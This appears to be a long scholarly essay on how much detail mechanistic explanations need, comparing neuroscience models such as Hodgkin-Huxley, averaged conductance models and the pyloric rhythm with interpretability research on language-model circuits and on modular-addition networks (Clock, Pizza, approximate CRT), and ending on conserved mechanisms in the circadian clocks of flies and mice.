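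The nerve circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm in crabs and lobsters has been both abstracted and idealized. It is part of the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls stomach muscles, and it makes three groups of neurons fire in turn. A diagram that shows which neurons inhibit which, but not how strongly, is an abstraction. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) idealized the circuit by simulating it with only one neuron of the type called PY, although a real animal has five to eight.

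The induction circuit can also illustrate both. Describing the induction head as attending to the token after the earlier match, without giving the share of attention, is an abstraction. Saying that it attends only to that token is an idealization, because about 3% of its attention went elsewhere in the six-token example.

When someone adds a detail that an abstraction left out, the rest of the description can stay as it is, but correcting an idealization may change what the description predicts. For example, replacing a model's single PY neuron with several would allow them to fire at different times.

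Abstraction and idealization are easy to confuse in diagrams. When a circuit diagram has no arrow between two heads, the researcher may have left out a weak connection, or may mean that there is none. If the connection exists, the diagram is an abstraction if the researcher left it out, and false if the researcher meant that there was none.

The philosophers Alan Love and Marco Nathan argue that biologists often deliberately misrepresent causal relations when they explain mechanisms. This conflicts with the view of several mechanists, who advise representing accurately whatever makes a difference to the outcome. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, considers idealization indispensable for systems like brains, because a model without it might be as complex as what it is meant to explain. The idealizations he lists include modelling a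 single phenomenon of a mechanism with several functions, combining several factors into one variable, and simplifying the causal structure. The usual account of the indirect object circuit does all three. It covers one task performed by heads that also do other things, groups the heads into classes, and omits many weaker connections.

### How much detail an explanation needs

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) proposed that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Its variables should correspond to parts, activities or their properties, and the dependencies between variables should correspond to causal relations between the parts.

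A model that fails this requirement only redescribes the phenomenon. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, discuss "phenomenal" models, which describe a mechanism's inputs and outputs but not its relevant internal causal structure. For example, a formula might use sentence length to predict how often GPT-2 picks the wrong name. Even if its predictions were perfect, the formula wouldn't explain how GPT-2 picks a name.

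Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, interprets Kaplan and Craver as also holding that a model explains more as it includes more relevant detail. Siegel and Craver deny that the mapping requirement implies this, or that a model must describe every detail of the mechanism.

In a later reply to their critics, Craver and Kaplan argued that only relevant details count, and that relevance depends on the contrast someone wants to explain. The induction head's match is relevant to why GPT-2 predicts "fox" rather than "saw", but a small difference in the match's strength probably isn't. The strength is relevant to why the logit of "fox" rises by 3 rather than 2.

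This is a reasonable answer, but researchers still have to work out which details are relevant to each contrast. They also have to decide how many levels down the explanation should go, because the details of each relevant part's own mechanism also make a difference.

Levy and Bechtel hold that a pattern of connections can be explanatory by itself, but their example of a feedforward loop still meets the mapping requirement. X, Y and Z stand for real molecules, and the arrows stand for real effects.

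Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, also philosophers of science, disagree with the mechanists more deeply. They argue that a "minimal model" can explain how real systems behave even if it has very little in common with them. One of their examples models a fluid as particles that hop between points on a grid. No real fluid is like this, yet the model reproduces the flow of many real fluids. They think the explanation comes from a separate demonstration that the molecular details make no difference to the flow. Ross argues that a mathematical model in neuroscience explains in this way and doesn't fit the mechanists' framework.

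Batterman and Rice set a high standard for leaving out details. By that standard, a researcher can drop a detail from a circuit schema only after showing that it makes no difference, either mathematically or by varying it and observing what happens.

### The Hodgkin and Huxley equations

The best-known test case in this debate is the model of the action potential, the brief voltage spike that neurons use to signal. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published it in 1952, based on their experiments on the squid giant axon. The current *I* across the membrane is

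*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *g*_K *n*⁴(*V* − *V*_K) + *g*_Na *m*³*h*(*V* − *V*_Na) + *g*_L(*V* − *V*_L)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, where *V* is the voltage and *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other terms are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak current. Each *g* is a maximal conductance, which measures how easily the ions can cross the membrane when it is most permeable to them. *V*_K, *V*_Na and *V*_L are the voltages at which each current stops.

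The variables *n*, *m* and *h* lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time. When the voltage rises, *m* increases quickly, so sodium flows in and raises the voltage further. Then *h* falls, which shuts off the sodium current, and *n* rises, which lets potassium out and brings the voltage back down.

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the powers to fit their measurements. When *n* goes from 0.5 to 0.9, *n*⁴ goes from about 0.06 to 0.66, so the potassium conductance rises slowly at first and then steeply, as it does in the axon. They noted that the equation would make sense if four particles in the membrane all had to be in the right place before potassium could pass. But they didn't treat the good fit as evidence that such particles exist.

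Hodgkin and Huxley didn't know what changed the conductances, and they said that their equations did not explain this. Craver argues that their model was therefore a mathematical description of the action potential together with a mechanism sketch. On his account, later researchers turned the sketch into an explanation by discovering ion channels and how they work.

Levy has replied that the equations leave out the molecules with good reason. A membrane contains many channels, each of which opens and closes abruptly, and together they change the conductance smoothly. The model explains the whole cell's behaviour as the total of these small events, and the details of any single event would not improve the explanation.

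Both sides have a point, and distinguishing a sketch from a schema helps to separate the two points. In 1952 nobody could have filled in the channels, so the account of the changing conductances was a sketch. Researchers now know enough to fill them in or leave them out, so the same equations can serve as a schema.

Whether such equations explain anything also depends on the question. Siegel and Craver point out that the ideal gas law can help explain why a balloon burst when heated with a hair dryer, but not why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more precisely. Similarly, Hodgkin and Huxley's equations explain why an axon produces a smaller spike in a solution with less sodium, since this lowers *V*_Na. They don't explain why the membrane lets sodium through when the voltage rises, because *m* and *h* merely describe that change.

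The equations are also detailed enough for analysing some interventions. *High-Frequency Stimulation of Excitable Cells and Networks* uses them to analyse how rapid electrical stimulation affects a neuron, without modelling individual channels. But somebody designing a drug to block sodium channels would need to know the channels' structure.

### Averages that describe no working neuron

Researchers often build a model or schema by averaging several cases. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) showed how this can go wrong in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*. They measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron from 22 crabs, and each conductance varied about three- to fourfold between animals. Researchers would usually put the average values into a model.

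To see what averaging would do, they simulated 2,000 neurons with equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's, choosing five maximal conductances at random for each one. Of these, 164 fired repeated bursts of one spike each. They treated these 164 as measurements of one type of neuron and averaged their conductances. A model neuron built from the averages fired three spikes per burst.

The two conductances that mattered most were those for sodium and for one of the potassium currents (in millisiemens per square centimetre):

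| Model neuron | Sodium | Potassium | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Second example | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Third example | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough sodium current to start it and enough potassium current to reset the voltage after the first spike. It therefore fires only once if either conductance is low. On a graph of one conductance against the other, the single-spike neurons form an L shape, and their average lies in the empty space between the arms of the L.

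Giving a range around the average didn't solve the problem. Golowasch and colleagues sampled 500 more sets of conductances from within one standard deviation of the average, taking into account how the conductances varied together, and only 28% produced single-spike neurons. Plotting the sodium and potassium conductances against each other revealed the problem, but looking at either one alone would not have, because its values did not fall into two separate groups. Such a plot requires measuring both conductances in the same neuron.

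In the same simulations, averaging worked for neurons that fired two or more spikes per burst. It fails when the average falls outside the region the real cases occupy.

For the single-spike neurons, "at least one of the two conductances is low" would be a good schema. It fits nearly all of them, whereas a list of average conductances, though much more detailed, fits none.

The same thing could happen with circuits. Suppose a later component responds if it receives more than 0.8 from either of two heads. In one network, the first head supplies 1 and the second supplies 0, and in another network these values are swapped. The component responds in both networks, but it wouldn't respond in their average, where each head supplies 0.5. A researcher who averages over prompts or networks should check that the averaged circuit works, or choose a real case that is typical of the group.

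### Many settings for one rhythm

Golowasch and colleagues varied the properties of a single neuron, while Prinz and colleagues varied a whole circuit, using a three-neuron model of the pyloric rhythm. The model's neurons were AB/PD (representing the pacemaker group), LP and PY, connected by seven inhibitory synapses.

They chose five versions of AB/PD, five of LP and six of PY. Each of the four synapses onto AB/PD and LP could have one of five strengths, and each of the three onto PY could have one of six. The total number of combinations was

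5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000

and they simulated all of them. About 4 million circuits, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A rhythm had to fall within the normal range on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%.

These circuits varied widely. They included all 150 combinations of the three neurons, and six of the seven synapses covered the full range of tested strengths, from no connection to 100 nanosiemens. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits. Even among circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% on every measure, most synapses varied over the whole range.

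A schema for the pyloric rhythm can therefore leave out the exact strength of most synapses, but it should state that the synapse from LP to PY is weak. The other strengths still matter, since almost 98% of the combinations failed the stricter test. None of these synapses needs one particular strength, but their strengths have to fit one another and the neurons they connect. A list of separate ranges would not show this, as was also true for the single-spike neurons.

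This example also shows that a detail makes little difference by varying it. But the evidence comes from a simplified model, which Prinz and colleagues call only semi-realistic. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports similar variety in another set of model pyloric circuits, whose rhythms were alike even though seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

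Circuits that behave alike under normal conditions can behave differently under stress. Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, describes experiments on crabs whose pyloric rhythm sped up but kept its pattern as the temperature rose from 7°C to 23°C. At higher temperatures the rhythm broke down differently in each animal, as one would expect if the animals had different conductances all along.

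A schema without those conductances would have predicted the rhythm well in cool water but would not have helped predict how it would fail in a particular crab. Ablation and patching also push a network outside its normal conditions. Two networks that look the same on ordinary text may therefore respond differently to the same intervention, and a schema that predicts their behavior on that text may not work for controlling them.

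### The same heads with different signals

Language model circuits can also differ from one prompt to the next within a single network. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt using a method they call ACC++. It starts from the score that determines how much a head attends from one position to another:

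score = *x*_dᵀ Ω *x*_s

Here *x*_d and *x*_s are the lists of numbers at the two positions, and Ω is a matrix belonging to the head. ACC++ splits Ω into pairs of directions, which act like separate channels. A signal is what one earlier component writes into one channel. The method calculates how much each signal contributes to the attention, then subtracts the most important ones until the attention falls below a threshold. The subtracted signals form the links of the circuit, and the method repeats this for the heads that wrote them. ACC++ needs one ordinary run of the network per prompt.

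Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to the indirect object task with 15 different wordings and both orders of the names, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, depending on whether the correct name came first ("Mary and John ... John gave") or second ("John and Mary ... John gave"), and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed a larger number of small groups based on the wording instead.

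To compare GPT-2's two groups, they picked from each group the circuit most similar, on average, to the others in it. This avoids the problem with averages, because each chosen circuit comes from a real prompt. The two circuits shared many signals, but head 9.9, one of the Name Movers, received very different ones, even though they arrived at the same word.

In one sentence, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name comes second. Four attention heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that an automated system described as "second item in a parallel pair", and another head wrote the matching signal at "to". Head 9.9 then attended to "Kelly". This mechanism can't work when the right name comes first. For those sentences, the system described the signals more generally, for example as tokens that repeat or mirror an earlier element.

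Franco and colleagues conclude that the two name orders use different mechanisms, which may be right, but part of the evidence has another possible explanation. The signals reaching head 9.9 had a negative similarity, meaning they pointed in roughly opposite directions. Wang and colleagues had found that the Name Movers receive a signal about position. If one direction represented "first" at one end and "second" at the other, the two name orders would also produce opposite signals, and the schema would need only one variable with two values.

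The descriptions point to a larger difference, but one language model wrote them and another judged them, and Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive. One could test this by taking the signal from a sentence with one name order and inserting it into a sentence with the other. If both orders use a single position variable, head 9.9 should switch to the wrong name.

They found a similar pattern across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts used many of the same heads, but often with language-specific signals. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though this finding is based on only six pairs of languages.

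A schema that specifies only the heads and their roles would treat all of these as the same circuit, while one that also specifies the signals would distinguish some of them. Both schemas could be accurate, but someone who wants to change the model's answer by editing a signal needs the one that specifies the signals.

### What to record beside a circuit schema

**Strengths and thresholds.** In the six-token example of the induction circuit, a match scored 5, everything else scored 0, and the match received 97% of the attention. In a text of 1,000 tokens with the same scores, its share would be

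exp(5) / (exp(5) + 999) ≈ 0.13

The match would have to score about 10.3 to get back to 97%. The schema fits both texts, but without the scores nobody could predict that the circuit might be too weak in the longer one. Nor could a researcher tell how large an intervention would need to be. The record should give typical strengths with their spread, preferably from the same runs so that others can see which values occur together. It should also include any cut-off used to decide what belongs in the circuit. With a lower attention threshold, for example, ACC++ would have to subtract more signals, and the circuit would grow.

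A schema describes what a head does for one behaviour and leaves out interference from the head's other computations. Franco and colleagues cite research showing that a single head can carry out several independent computations. This mainly affects interventions. Disabling GPT-2's induction heads to stop it from repeating text may also damage its ability to identify indirect objects, since those heads supply a signal for that task. Interference can also affect predictions if another computation outweighs the circuit. Researchers should list the other known uses of each component and report what else changes when they ablate it.

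**Unexplained parts.** Some gaps in a circuit description make it partly a sketch. Franco and colleagues' automated system found descriptions that passed a statistical test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Google's larger Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also doesn't trace what causes an MLP to send a signal. These gaps weaken explanation most. Predictions may still be good on the kinds of input already tested, though errors are harder to predict. The record should mark each unknown step where it occurs in the sequence, because a single faithfulness score doesn't show where the gaps are.

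**Dependence on the prompt.** A circuit found with one set of sentences may use different signals, or different heads, on another. This makes predictions about new wording unreliable, and it can lead a researcher to intervene on a signal that the new prompt doesn't use. An explanation can still be correct for the prompts it covers. Researchers should report results for each template as well as the average. (Wording is less of a concern for tasks with a fixed input format, such as modular addition, where the schema drops other details.)

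Idealizations need their own entries, which should state what is false and how the truth would change the result. For the indirect object schema, the whole record might start like this:

| Entry | Content | Uses most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Name Movers give the right name 0.59 of their attention on average | Prediction, intervention |
| Other uses | Induction heads also continue repeated sequences | Intervention |
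| Unknown steps | Why the S-Inhibition heads attend where they do, and what the MLPs contribute | Explanation |
| Prompts | 15 wordings and two name orders, with different signals reaching head 9.9 in each order | Prediction, intervention |
| Idealization | The three-step algorithm treats the object in the sentence as irrelevant, although it affects some of GPT-2's errors | Prediction of errors |

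## A worked example: circuits for modular addition

Modular addition is a useful test of how much detail a circuit schema can omit, because researchers have described the same small networks at several levels of abstraction. The task is to add two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and give the remainder when the sum is divided by a fixed number *n*, the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 gives 1. The network receives *a* and *b* as arbitrary tokens and produces a logit for each of the *n* possible answers. Many experiments use *n* = 59, which allows only 3,481 pairs, so researchers can test every one.

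### The Clock and the Pizza

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that a one-layer transformer solved this task by placing the numbers around circles and adding their angles. This mechanism became known as the Clock. Each circle has a whole-number frequency *f*, and neighbouring numbers are *w* = 2π*f*/*n* apart on it. The network represents *a* by the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), and *b* in the same way. It then finds the point at the combined angle:

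cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

The logit for each possible answer *c* is cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

With *n* = 12 and *f* = 1, each step around the circle is 30°. The number 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1). The formulas give (0.87, 0.5), which is at 30°, the position of 1. The neighbouring answers, 0 and 2, get logits of 0.87.

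The Clock has to multiply numbers that come from *a* by numbers that come from *b*, which attention can do. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers with attention fixed at the same value everywhere, so that it could only add. These networks also learned the task, but seemed to use a different mechanism, the Pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two points:

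midpoint = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line it is. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. Two ReLU units are enough to make an absolute value, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The resulting logit is approximately

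|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

For 10 + 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), on the line at 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. But the midpoint is close to the centre, which makes the signal weak. On the twelve-number circle, the right answer gets these logits:

| Sum | Right answer | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
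| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although 2 + 8 has a different answer. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles with different frequencies, so that pairs opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks with *n* = 59, one with uniform attention and one with ordinary, learned attention. When they isolated each of the three main circles in the uniform-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. This network got 32.8% of answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the network with learned attention got every answer right with three circles.

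The mechanism that networks learned changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the strength of attention was increased. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch, and some networks may have combined the two mechanisms.

These results looked like a counterexample to universality, the claim that similar circuits form in different networks. A small change in architecture seemed to produce a different algorithm, even though the training data and accuracy were the same. Nobody could explain a third group of networks, which didn't arrange their embeddings in circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular embeddings, compared with between 6% and 12% of deeper ones.

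### From exact remainders to approximate cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to fill in one template, which they base on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, if *n* is a product of factors and no two of them share a divisor greater than 1, any whole number from 0 to *n* − 1 can be identified from its remainders on division by those factors.

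Take *n* = 91 = 7 × 13 and the sum 50 + 51:

1. Divided by 7, the two numbers leave 1 and 2, so the answer must leave 3. The candidates are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on up to 87.
2. Divided by 13, they leave 11 and 12, which add up to 23, so the answer must leave 10. The candidates are 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88.
3. Only 10 is on both lists, and 50 + 51 = 101 does leave 10 when divided by 91.

Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that all leave the same remainder. A network could represent these two cosets with waves, because on 91 numbers a wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 steps and one of frequency 7 repeats every 13. If the network added the two waves, the right answer would score 2 and the next-highest answers, each 14 steps away, would score about 1.89. The network would be correct by only a small margin, so more frequencies would help.

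The theorem can't split up a prime modulus such as 59, so McCracken and colleagues relax the idea of a coset. On 66 numbers, a wave of frequency 11 has its full height of 1 at every multiple of 6 (0, 6, 12 and so on), and these multiples form an exact coset. On 67 numbers, a wave of the same frequency has a height of 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6, 0.98 at 12 and 0.59 at 60. Numbers a few steps of 6 apart still get similar values, and McCracken and colleagues call a set of such numbers an approximate coset.

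Their model of a "simple neuron" has one frequency and two phases, *s* and *t*. Before ReLU, its activation is

cos *w*(*a* − *s*) + cos *w*(*b* − *t*)

and it contributes to the logit of each answer *k* in proportion to cos *w*(*k* − *s* − *t*). It is therefore most active when *a* is near *s* and *b* is near *t*, counted in the right steps, and it then supports answers near *s* + *t*. The template, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, has a number of frequencies that grows with the logarithm of *n*. For each frequency, neurons with different phases pick out different approximate cosets that may contain the answer. Many numbers do well at one frequency, but only the right answer does well at all of them.

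McCracken and colleagues tested this on MLPs and on transformers with uniform or learned attention, with one to four layers. They fitted sine waves to the neurons' activity and replaced that activity with the fitted values. For many combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights), all ten networks trained with that combination kept 100% accuracy. In MLPs, waves in *a* and *b* separately were enough at every layer. In transformers, the later layers also needed waves in *a* + *b*, like those of the Clock.

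The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for moduli up to 4,999 in MLPs and 4,013 in transformers. With *n* = 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets. The unexplained embeddings were also fairly ordinary. Zhong and colleagues had plotted pairs of principal components (the directions in which embeddings vary most), and the plots looked strange when the two components belonged to circles of different frequencies.

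This is good evidence that the neurons are wave-like, but going from waves to approximate cosets adds little. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem about cosets, because they defined "approximate coset" to fit. The definition also sets no useful limit on size, so an approximate coset can cover the whole circle. The template would be easier to refute if it specified how wide the cosets may be.

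Even the sine wave may not be essential. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) constructs idealized networks from cosines and from square waves, which switch abruptly between two values. It proves that both versions almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the hidden layer grows without limit. A cautious schema would therefore require neurons that repeat at one frequency, without specifying the shape of the wave.

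### How many frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many different frequencies, *m*, a network needs. They model the logit of answer *k* as

*h*(*k*) = cos *w*₁(*k* − *a* − *b*) + … + cos *w*ₘ(*k* − *a* − *b*)

so the right answer scores *m*. Let *δ* be the required lead over every wrong answer, as a share of *m*, and let *ρ* be the required probability of getting that lead when the frequencies are random. It is enough that

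*m* > [2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)] / [ln(π/*δ*) − 1]

For *n* = 59, *ρ* = 0.9 and *δ* = 0.1, this is

(8.16 + 3.22) / 2.45 ≈ 4.65

so five of the 29 available frequencies should suffice. The right answer then scores 5 and, with at least 90% probability, every wrong answer scores below 4.5. For *n* = 4,999, the same requirements take only nine frequencies out of 2,499.

The paper presents this as a theorem, though its appendix also describes the result as a heuristic. It depends on several assumptions:

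- Every neuron is a simple neuron, and the neurons for each frequency together favour the right answer most.
- All frequencies contribute equally.
- The frequencies are random.
- Two approximations hold. One replaces each cosine with the start of its Taylor series, which makes the lead look larger than it is. The other is Stirling's approximation for a factorial-like function, which makes the bound more cautious.

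The second assumption is doubtful for Pizza networks. The formula for *h*(*k*) sums Clock logits and leaves out the Pizza's extra factor, which averages about 0.64 and can be close to 0 for some pairs. A Pizza network may therefore need more frequencies than the bound suggests, which would fit the 91.4% accuracy that Zhong and colleagues measured with three circles.

Random frequencies are a better assumption, at least for prime moduli. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses the early training of a simplified network in which each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. These frequencies compete within each neuron, and one has an advantage if it starts out stronger and with its phases closer to alignment. On this account, the starting weights largely determine which frequencies a network uses, so a schema should leave the frequencies as variables.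 The preference for exact cosets at *n* = 66 shows that the choice of frequencies isn't always fully random.

The bound also doesn't predict how many frequencies a trained network will learn. One-layer MLPs that receive each number as a separate input learn all 29 frequencies when *n* = 59, but MLPs with trainable embeddings or more layers learn only a few. McCracken and colleagues don't know why the results differ.

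### The geometry of the first layer

In December 2025, several of the same researchers tested more directly whether the Clock and the Pizza are different mechanisms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) looked at all the neurons of one frequency together and asked what shape the neurons' activity forms over all 3,481 input pairs when *n* = 59.

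The answer depends on the phases. If the two phases of a simple neuron are equal, its activation before ReLU is

(cos *wa* + cos *wb*) cos *φ* + (sin *wa* + sin *wb*) sin *φ*

where *φ* is the shared phase, written as an angle. Every neuron of that frequency then depends on the same two sums, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and the activity forms a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons need all four sines and cosines, and the activity forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. No collection of simple neurons can produce the Clock's circle at this stage, because that would require products such as cos *wa* cos *wb*.

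Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied four kinds of network with one hidden layer. Two were transformers, one with uniform attention and one with learned attention. The other two were MLPs, one that added the embeddings of *a* and *b* and one that placed them side by side. The main text gives 703 as the total number of networks, while the appendix gives it as the number of each kind. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (*a*, *b*) that activated it most. In both transformers and the adding MLP, these pairs were mostly close to *a* = *b*, as expected if the phases were equal. In the side-by-side MLP, the pairs were spread widely.

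The two transformers were only 0.03 apart on a standard measure of difference between distributions, while the two MLPs were 0.29 apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues used as examples of the Clock and the Pizza, and found nearly the same disc in both. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

The downloaded networks are strong evidence that the two mechanisms have a similar first layer, but the conclusion goes too far. Simple neurons rule out the Clock by definition, and according to the appendix, some neurons in the learned-attention networks also carry a wave in *a* + *b*. Those networks still differ by 0.78 from the uniform-attention ones on gradient symmetricity, which measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of *a* and *b*. Networks with learned attention seem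 to mostly start like a Pizza and add some of the Clock's multiplication.

The torus also helps separate what the task requires from what the architecture adds. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) argue that circular embeddings form because networks learn the symmetries of addition, such as *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*. In their experiments, networks reliably reached perfect test accuracy once their predictions violated these symmetries by less than a certain amount. But all four architectures that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied learned the same symmetric task, and only one formed a torus. Symmetry may therefore explain why the circles form, but not whether a network combines them into a disc or a torus.

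### The dispute over permutations

McCracken and colleagues want their template to cover more than addition. Modular addition is an operation on a group, a set whose elements combine according to certain rules. Another group consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five items, and here the network's task is to find which rearrangement results from doing two in sequence. Two studies of the same kind of one-layer network reached different conclusions about how it performs this task.

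*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains the networks in terms of representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each rearrangement, so that multiplying the matrices for two rearrangements gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. On this account, the network learns such matrices and multiplies them. The Clock would be a special case in which the matrices are rotations of a circle.

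Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found cosets instead. Suppose the network has to combine two shuffles of five cards. The first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place *j*, and the second moves the card in place *i* to place 1. Together they move a card from place 5 to place 1 only if *i* = *j*. In one of their examples, a neuron adds two numbers:

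| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for *i* | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number for *j* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The total is 0 exactly when *i* = *j*. If *i* = 4 and *j* = 2, for instance, it is −4. ReLU also outputs 0 for negative totals, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. If both neurons output 0, the combined shuffle belongs to the coset of shuffles that move a card from place 5 to place 1. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and finishing places identify the shuffle.

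Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both accounts had missed, in which the matrices permute a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The signal a neuron receives from one input depends only on where the matrix sends one of these vectors, so in that example it can have only five values. The neuron therefore uses a representation and is also constant on cosets.

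Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network. If the explanation is good, the program can prove a high minimum without trying every input. The program ran three times faster than checking all 14,400 pairs and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55%, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof is too loose to show that the explanation holds.

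McCracken and colleagues treat Stander and colleagues' results as a refutation of the representation account, and conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. Given Wu and colleagues' findings, "refutation" seems too strong. The conjecture may still be right, but McCracken and colleagues did not test any groups between the cyclic groups of modular addition and the permutation groups.

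### What the template predicts and what it leaves out

The original descriptions of the Clock and the Pizza deal with one frequency at a time, so they don't predict how many frequencies a network will learn. McCracken and colleagues' template predicts that the number will grow slowly with the modulus in several architectures, and their experiments support this. This result favors the template over the Clock less than it seems to, because anyone could have derived the same bound by adding up the Clock's logits. The preference for exact cosets is weaker evidence for the template, because early signs of that preference led McCracken and colleagues to it.

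The simple-neuron model also predicted a torus in networks that place the embeddings side by side. Neither the Clock nor the Pizza includes this shape, although both are less abstract than the simple-neuron model.

The template doesn't specify whether the network combines *a* with *b* in attention or in the ReLU units, or whether the strength of the signal depends on *a* − *b*. Someone who only wants to predict a network's answer can ignore both details, because all of these networks are almost always right.

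Whether the template alone predicts the result of an intervention depends on the experiment. If a researcher replaces the activity at every frequency with activity from another pair, the network should give the other pair's answer under either mechanism. But if the researcher patches only one frequency, inserting its activity from 6 + 7 into 10 + 3 on the twelve-number circle, the mechanisms differ. Both sums equal 1, so a Clock's logit for that answer would stay at 1, while a Pizza's would rise from 0.26 to 0.97. If the researcher removes frequencies, a Pizza network fails first on pairs that are nearly opposite on the remaining circles, and the researcher could not identify those pairs from the template alone.

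Researchers could also help settle how much of the Clock remains in networks with learned attention by replacing a trained network's attention with its average over all pairs. If the network depends on attention to multiply, its accuracy should fall sharply, but if it mainly averages the two points, most answers should stay right. Until someone runs this experiment, a schema meant for interventions should include the factor |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| as an optional part, and researchers should measure it in each new network.

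## Reasons to expect the same circuit in another network

Modular-addition networks take so little compute to train that researchers can look for a circuit in hundreds of them. With large language models they usually analyse one or a few, so they need a reason to expect the same circuit in others. Biologists have two reasons to expect a mechanism found in one organism to occur in another. Homology, which is similarity due to descent from a common ancestor, supports inferences among relatives. Convergence, which is similarity that arose independently under similar pressures and constraints, supports inferences between systems that face the same problem, even if they are only distantly related.

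### Inheritance in the clocks of flies and mice

*Generalization and Discovery by Assuming Conserved Mechanisms* (Bechtel, 2009) describes how biologists provisionally assume that related species have kept most of a mechanism's parts, operations and organization, and then look for differences. Its example is the internal clock that gives animals a rhythm of about 24 hours, even in constant darkness.

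In fruit flies, researchers traced the clock to a gene called *per*. Its protein, PER, builds up in the cell, moves into the nucleus and shuts off its own gene. As PER breaks down, the gene becomes active again and the cycle repeats. But PER can't bind to DNA, and neither can TIM, the protein PER needs to enter the nucleus. So PER must have been interfering with something else that switched the gene on.

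Researchers found this activator, which consists of the proteins CLOCK and BMAL1, in mice before they found it in flies. Fly researchers then searched for a relative of the mouse *Clock* gene and soon found one. Others started from the fly gene *per* and found that mammals have three versions of it. The mouse protein they examined was about 44% identical to the fly's.

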